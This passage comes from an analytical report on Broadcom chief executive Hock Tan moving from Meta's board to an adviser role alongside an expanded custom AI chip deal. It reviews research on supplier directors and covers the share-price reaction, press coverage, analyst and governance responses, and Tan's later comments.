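If the study measures return on assets as a fraction, as is usual, 0.023 means 2.3 percentage points. Every estimate is positive, which suggests a real benefit, but the largest is about four times the smallest. The instruments may also be invalid, because an industry in which many companies appoint suppliers' executives as directors may differ in other ways that affect profits, and well-connected directors may improve a company without a supplier's help.

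Minnick and Raman's instruments have a similar weakness. One of the instruments they use to predict whether a supplier has a board seat is the customer's own research spending. But a customer that spends heavily on research may lead its suppliers to do the same, whoever sits on its board. Meta's AI programme could have had this effect on Broadcom.

Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, uses a more convincing instrument, directors' retirement age. Many large US companies make directors retire at a fixed age, commonly 70, 72 or 75. When a shared director leaves for this reason, the timing has little to do with relations between the two companies. Using age 72, Shi found that a shared director made a company 1.01% more likely to copy the other's large dividend increase and 0.64% more likely to copy its sale of new shares. The result held after Shi allowed for customer-supplier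 ties.

Before this correction, the estimate for dividend increases was only 0.43%. Selection can therefore make a director's influence look smaller as well as larger. The effect was weaker when the shared director was a senior executive, as Tan was. Shi's work shows that directors spread decisions from one board to another, but it did not study what companies buy or how much they pay, so it does not show that shared directors lead to orders.

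### How far this applies to Meta

Broadcom depended on Meta much less than most suppliers in this research depended on their customers. In Minnick and Raman's sample, the customer accounted for an average of 33% of the supplier's sales, with a median of 12%, while Meta's payments were 3.6% of Broadcom's revenue in 2025. The researchers began with customers that suppliers had named in their accounts, usually because they brought in more than 10% of revenue, so their sample would probably have excluded Meta and Broadcom. They found a stronger link between board seats and investment when the supplier relied heavily on the customer.

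Custom accelerators fit the theory in another respect, because a layout made for MTIA is of little use to anyone else. But Meta pays Broadcom directly for design and engineering, so Broadcom has less of its own money at risk. The April agreement also gives Broadcom a commitment of more than a gigawatt. If Tan's seat was meant to reassure Broadcom, the contract may now do so more effectively.

Tan's conflict of interest was larger than usual, even though Broadcom depended little on Meta. The 2023 study reports that about 90% of its supplier directors counted as independent because the business was worth less than 2% of the supplier's revenue. Meta's payments to Broadcom exceeded 2% of Broadcom's revenue in 2025, so findings about suppliers with minor contracts are a poor guide to Tan's case.

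The 2023 study also left out companies that sell to consumers. Meta is hard to classify because businesses buy its ads and consumers use its apps. More importantly, most of these studies describe average effects across companies whose boards can outvote or replace the chief executive. Zuckerberg's control of Meta limits what Tan's vote could add and how well the other directors could protect the company if Tan's advice favored Broadcom.

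Even with perfect data on Meta's profits, researchers could not tell how Tan's presence on the board affected the company. If it changed the price Meta paid Broadcom by 5%, the difference on the 2025 payments would be about $115 million, too little to stand out at a company planning at least $135 billion of capital spending in 2026. Researchers would need the bids, the contract prices and data on the chips' performance, all of which are private.

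### After the director leaves

None of these studies covers a supplier's executive who leaves a customer's board to become its adviser. Such research would be difficult because companies rarely have to disclose their outside advisers. Researchers would mostly see the advisers companies chose to announce, who may not be typical.

*Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* finds that companies with more directors from related industries publish more accurate forecasts, even in settings where those directors are unlikely to monitor managers. Their knowledge therefore seems useful apart from any supervision they provide. The finding may not hold for advisers, because the study covers only directors.

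Ding, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Social Embeddedness and Supply Chains*, found that when personal ties between two companies' leaders ended, the companies were significantly more likely to stop trading if they had done business before the ties formed. If the ties came first, the effect on trade was negligible. A weakening business relationship could end both the ties and the trade, so the pattern does not prove that losing a director causes a supplier to lose orders.

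Broadcom was supplying Meta before Tan joined the board, so the two companies belong to the group whose trade was more likely to end. But Tan is still tied to Meta as an adviser, and the companies expanded their business as he left the board. If the adviser role keeps him as close to Zuckerberg as the board seat did, the study gives little reason to expect Meta to buy less from Broadcom.

Disclosure may matter more than Tan's title. A 2006 SEC rule required companies to explain how they oversee related-party transactions, and *Economic Consequences of Corporate Governance Disclosure* (2019) finds that the rule made such deals less common among S&P 1500 companies. The reduction was associated with a lower cost of capital and a higher Tobin's Q, especially at companies with weak monitoring. Because the rule applied to listed companies generally, its effect is hard to separate from other changes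 at the time. Still, the finding is a reason to care that Meta will probably no longer have to report its payments to Broadcom now that Tan is only an adviser.

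## How did investors, analysts and the press receive the move?

Most reporters treated Tan's departure from the board as a detail of the chip deal, and analysts' public comments on the deal were mostly about other things. Broadcom's shares rose, but investors learned of his new role and the deal at the same time, so the rise can't show what they thought of the role.

### Share prices

The announcement came after the stock market closed on Tuesday 14 April. Broadcom rose 3.2% and Meta 0.5% in after-hours trading, according to *Why Did AVGO Stock Jump Over 3% In After-Hours Trading Today?* (Malik, 2026) on the investors' site Stocktwits. Other reports gave slightly different figures, probably because prices kept moving through the evening. The Reuters story *Hock Tan Leaves Meta Board As It Extends Custom AI Chips Deal* (Babu, 2026) put Broadcom's gain at 3.5%, while Benzinga's *Meta, Broadcom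 Extend Multi-Year AI Chip Partnership* (2026) put it at 3.02%. Both described Meta as roughly flat.

On Wednesday Broadcom closed at $396.72, up 4.19%, and Meta at $673.10, up 1.60%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Broadcom rose much more than the main index of chip companies, which gained 0.2%. Meta matched the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index dominated by technology companies, so its rise may have had nothing to do with Broadcom. Meta had gained more, 4.41%, in Tuesday's regular session, before the news came out.

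Broadcom's shares were already rising quickly. On 6 April the company had announced its agreement with Google and Anthropic, under which it will produce Google's TPUs through 2031. The closing prices below come from the market data service Stock Alarm.

| Date in April 2026 | Broadcom's close | Change on the day | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $314.43 | 0.0% | Google and Anthropic agreements announced |
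| 7 | $333.97 | +6.2% | |
| 8 | $350.63 | +5.0% | Tan gives Meta notice, not yet public |
| 9 | $354.91 | +1.2% | |
| 10 | $371.55 | +4.7% | |
| 13 | $379.75 | +2.2% | |
| 14 | $380.78 | +0.3% | Meta deal and board change announced after the close |
| 15 | $396.72 | +4.2% | |
| 16 | $398.47 | +0.4% | Meta files its proxy statement |

Broadcom's shares had gained 21% in the six sessions before investors heard about the Meta deal, and they rose more in three of those sessions than on 15 April. The whole market was also recovering after a ceasefire in the US war with Iran. The S&P 500 rose 5.3% between 7 and 14 April, and the chip index closed higher for ten sessions in a row, as TheStreet Pro noted.

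The deal also answered a doubt about Broadcom's business. Reports earlier in the year had said that Meta was struggling to bring its latest MTIA chips to market, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026). Tan rejected them on Broadcom's March earnings call, saying that the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well". He was still a Meta director, so he was defending Meta's chip programme to Broadcom's investors. The deal's commitment of more than a gigawatt was better evidence than his assurance, and it gave investors a reason to buy Broadcom shares whether or not he stayed on Meta's board.

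Even if Meta had announced the board change by itself, the effect on its share price would probably have been too small to see. If Tan's departure helped Meta negotiate 5% off everything it buys from Broadcom, the yearly saving at 2025 levels would be less than 5 cents for each of Meta's roughly 2.5 billion shares, and less than 50 cents if the payments grew tenfold. By comparison, the shares rose $10.60 on 15 April.

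Small investors on Stocktwits were enthusiastic about Broadcom, as they had been before the move. The site's measure of sentiment towards the company was "extremely bullish", unchanged since the start of the previous week. One trader, who was hoping for a share price above $415, wrote, "I believe Hock Tan will deliver us to the Promised Land!" but did not mention Meta's board.

### How the press described the change

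Reuters and Bloomberg reported the departure without suggesting a motive. Babu and Malik both wrote that Tan would leave the board "as part of the deal", which could give the impression that the chip contract required him to go. Meta attributed the change to the deal, "given the scale of this expanded partnership", without saying that the deal required it. Bloomberg's opening paragraphs, carried by Bloomberg Law, avoid implying such a requirement by reporting the two events side by side.

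How prominently the coverage featured Tan depended partly on the editor. The version of the Reuters story under Babu's name mentions his departure from the board in its headline. The Manila Times ran the same text as *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions* (2026), which first mentions him in the third paragraph.

CNBC and TechSpot reported that Tan was leaving Meta's board but not that he would become an adviser. CNBC's story, which the Brazilian site Ubirata Online (2026) reposted, drew on Meta's filing and said he would not stand for re-election. TechSpot mentioned his departure only in its last paragraph. Anyone relying on these accounts would reasonably have concluded that his formal connection with Meta was ending.

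Other outlets described the new role more narrowly than Meta did. The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) put it in the subheading and described it as "focused specifically" on custom chip strategy. SiliconANGLE wrote that Tan would advise "only" on that strategy, and Reuters mentioned only chips. But Meta also wants Tan to help shape its infrastructure investments, as Malik reported. Those investments include data centres, networks and other companies' GPUs, so the narrower descriptions left out the part of the job in which Tan could affect how much Meta spends with Broadcom's competitors.

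Tom's Hardware was unusual in raising a conflict of interest. Anton Shilov wrote there that Tan was leaving "ostensibly to avoid a conflict of interest" and later that this was "likely" the aim. "Likely" fairly marks the motive as an inference, but "ostensibly" is more misleading because it usually describes a stated reason, and neither company had given this one.

The article's subheading said Tan would "control" Meta's chip plans, but in the text Shilov wrote that Tan would "guide" the roadmap and "influence" future investments, which is close to Meta's own wording. Editors often write subheadings, so the stronger word may not have been Shilov's. Shilov did notice the awkward part of the arrangement, because the article mentions the wish to avoid a conflict of interest alongside the influence Tan would have over what Meta buys.

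In one sentence of its announcement, Meta called Tan "a valued voice" on the board and said he had used his knowledge of silicon and systems architecture to advise the company as it developed AI hardware. The sentence deserved more attention, but none of the stories by Reuters, CNBC, SiliconANGLE, The Next Web, TechSpot or Tom's Hardware quoted it. If it is more than a courtesy, Tan was already giving Meta technical advice as a director, and his new job continues part of the old one. It does not show whether he stayed out of decisions about Broadcom while advising the company.

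The same six stories also left out how much Meta had been paying Broadcom. Reporters writing on 14 and 15 April could not have known the 2025 total, because Meta published it in its proxy statement on 16 April. But they could have used an earlier figure, since Reuters had reported the 2023 payments when Tan joined the board. Such figures are rarely public in the chip business, and Meta disclosed these only because Tan sat on its board. Including the payments in the news of his departure would have made it much clearer to readers why a board seat might be a problem.

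### Analysts

Analysts who wrote about the deal focused mainly on Broadcom's sales. James Schneider's team at Goldman Sachs said the partnership reinforced Broadcom's importance in AI infrastructure and, together with the Google and Anthropic agreements, broadened its customer base. Despite its headline, the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs resets Broadcom stock forecast* reports that Schneider kept Goldman's existing "buy" rating and its target price of $480, about 21% above the close on 15 April. The target was 30 times Goldman's $16 estimate of Broadcom's normalised earnings per share.

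The newspaper mentions Tan's change of role in nearly the same words as Meta's announcement, but attributes no opinion about it to Goldman. One risk Goldman listed was that Broadcom might lose custom chip business to competitors. Tan's role could affect that risk because it keeps him close to a customer that will later have to choose designers for new chips, but the article doesn't indicate that Goldman made this connection.

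*Meta's MTIA Partnership With Broadcom Solidifies the Future of XPUs*, Burke's (2026) note for the research firm Futurum, does not mention Tan. Burke thought the deal showed that moving data between chips was starting to limit performance more than the chips' own speed, which favours Broadcom because it also sells networking equipment. Futurum puts networking at a third of Broadcom's AI revenue. Burke recommended watching power and cooling, how Ethernet performs in large clusters, and how far MTIA's focus on inference limits its use compared with GPUs. Futurum discloses that it works or has worked for many technology companies, including those in the note.

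The omission is understandable, since these analysts were forecasting Broadcom's chip sales, and its chief executive's new title hardly changes those forecasts. It also can't be taken as the view of the whole profession, because banks send most of their research to paying clients, and other analysts may have discussed the conflict of interest there.

### Governance specialists, shareholders and rivals

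The clearest criticism from a governance specialist came almost a year before the move, when Glass Lewis objected to Tan's committee work. His departure from the board resolved that objection. Shareholders no longer vote on him, so governance specialists no longer have their usual occasion to give a new opinion.

Governance specialists have said little publicly about the adviser role itself. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) focuses on the resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, especially those about AI.

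The vote at Meta's annual meeting is only weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the move. In *Meta AGM Results*, corpgov recalculated support for the directors without Zuckerberg's votes. Peggy Alford, who chaired the committee that recommends which directors count as independent, had 56.3% support. Nancy Killefer, who chaired the committee responsible for reviewing deals with insiders, had 91.3%. If anger about Broadcom had driven the opposition, Killefer would probably have lost more votes.

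The lack of public complaint from shareholders does not mean that they approved. Large investment funds often raise concerns with companies in private, and Zuckerberg could have outvoted them anyway. Shareholders also had little to assess, because Meta had not published the terms of Tan's new role.

Broadcom's rivals have a different reason to be careful, since companies that hope to sell chips to Meta gain little by publicly criticising one of its advisers. Deutscher reported that Nvidia and AMD expanded their business with Meta in October, so Tan's role had not shut them out, though they might have sold more without it.

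### Remarks after April

Meta's corporate secretary, Kate Kelly, briefly noted Tan's retirement from the board at the annual meeting in May, according to Barchart (2026). Zuckerberg described four opportunities in AI at the meeting: better apps and advertising, personal agents, agents for businesses, and hardware. The April announcement remains the fullest known description of what Tan is supposed to do for Meta.

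At a financial conference in Singapore on 12 October, Tan said he expected the shortage of data centre chips to ease by 2028 or 2029, though demand for computing capacity might exceed supply into 2030. He also said that access to capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the industry (Deutscher, 2026, *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*). Two weeks later Meta announced its stock sale to pay for AI infrastructure. It is not known whether Tan advised Meta on the sale, but the subject falls within the broad job Meta gave him.

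At the same event, Tan said that OpenAI was still losing money because it was spending heavily on training, and that its results so far proved little except that frontier models could bring in a lot more revenue. OpenAI's losses were already well known, but Meta would still have reason to value his opinion of them, because he supplies OpenAI with chips and now advises Meta on how much to invest in its own chips.
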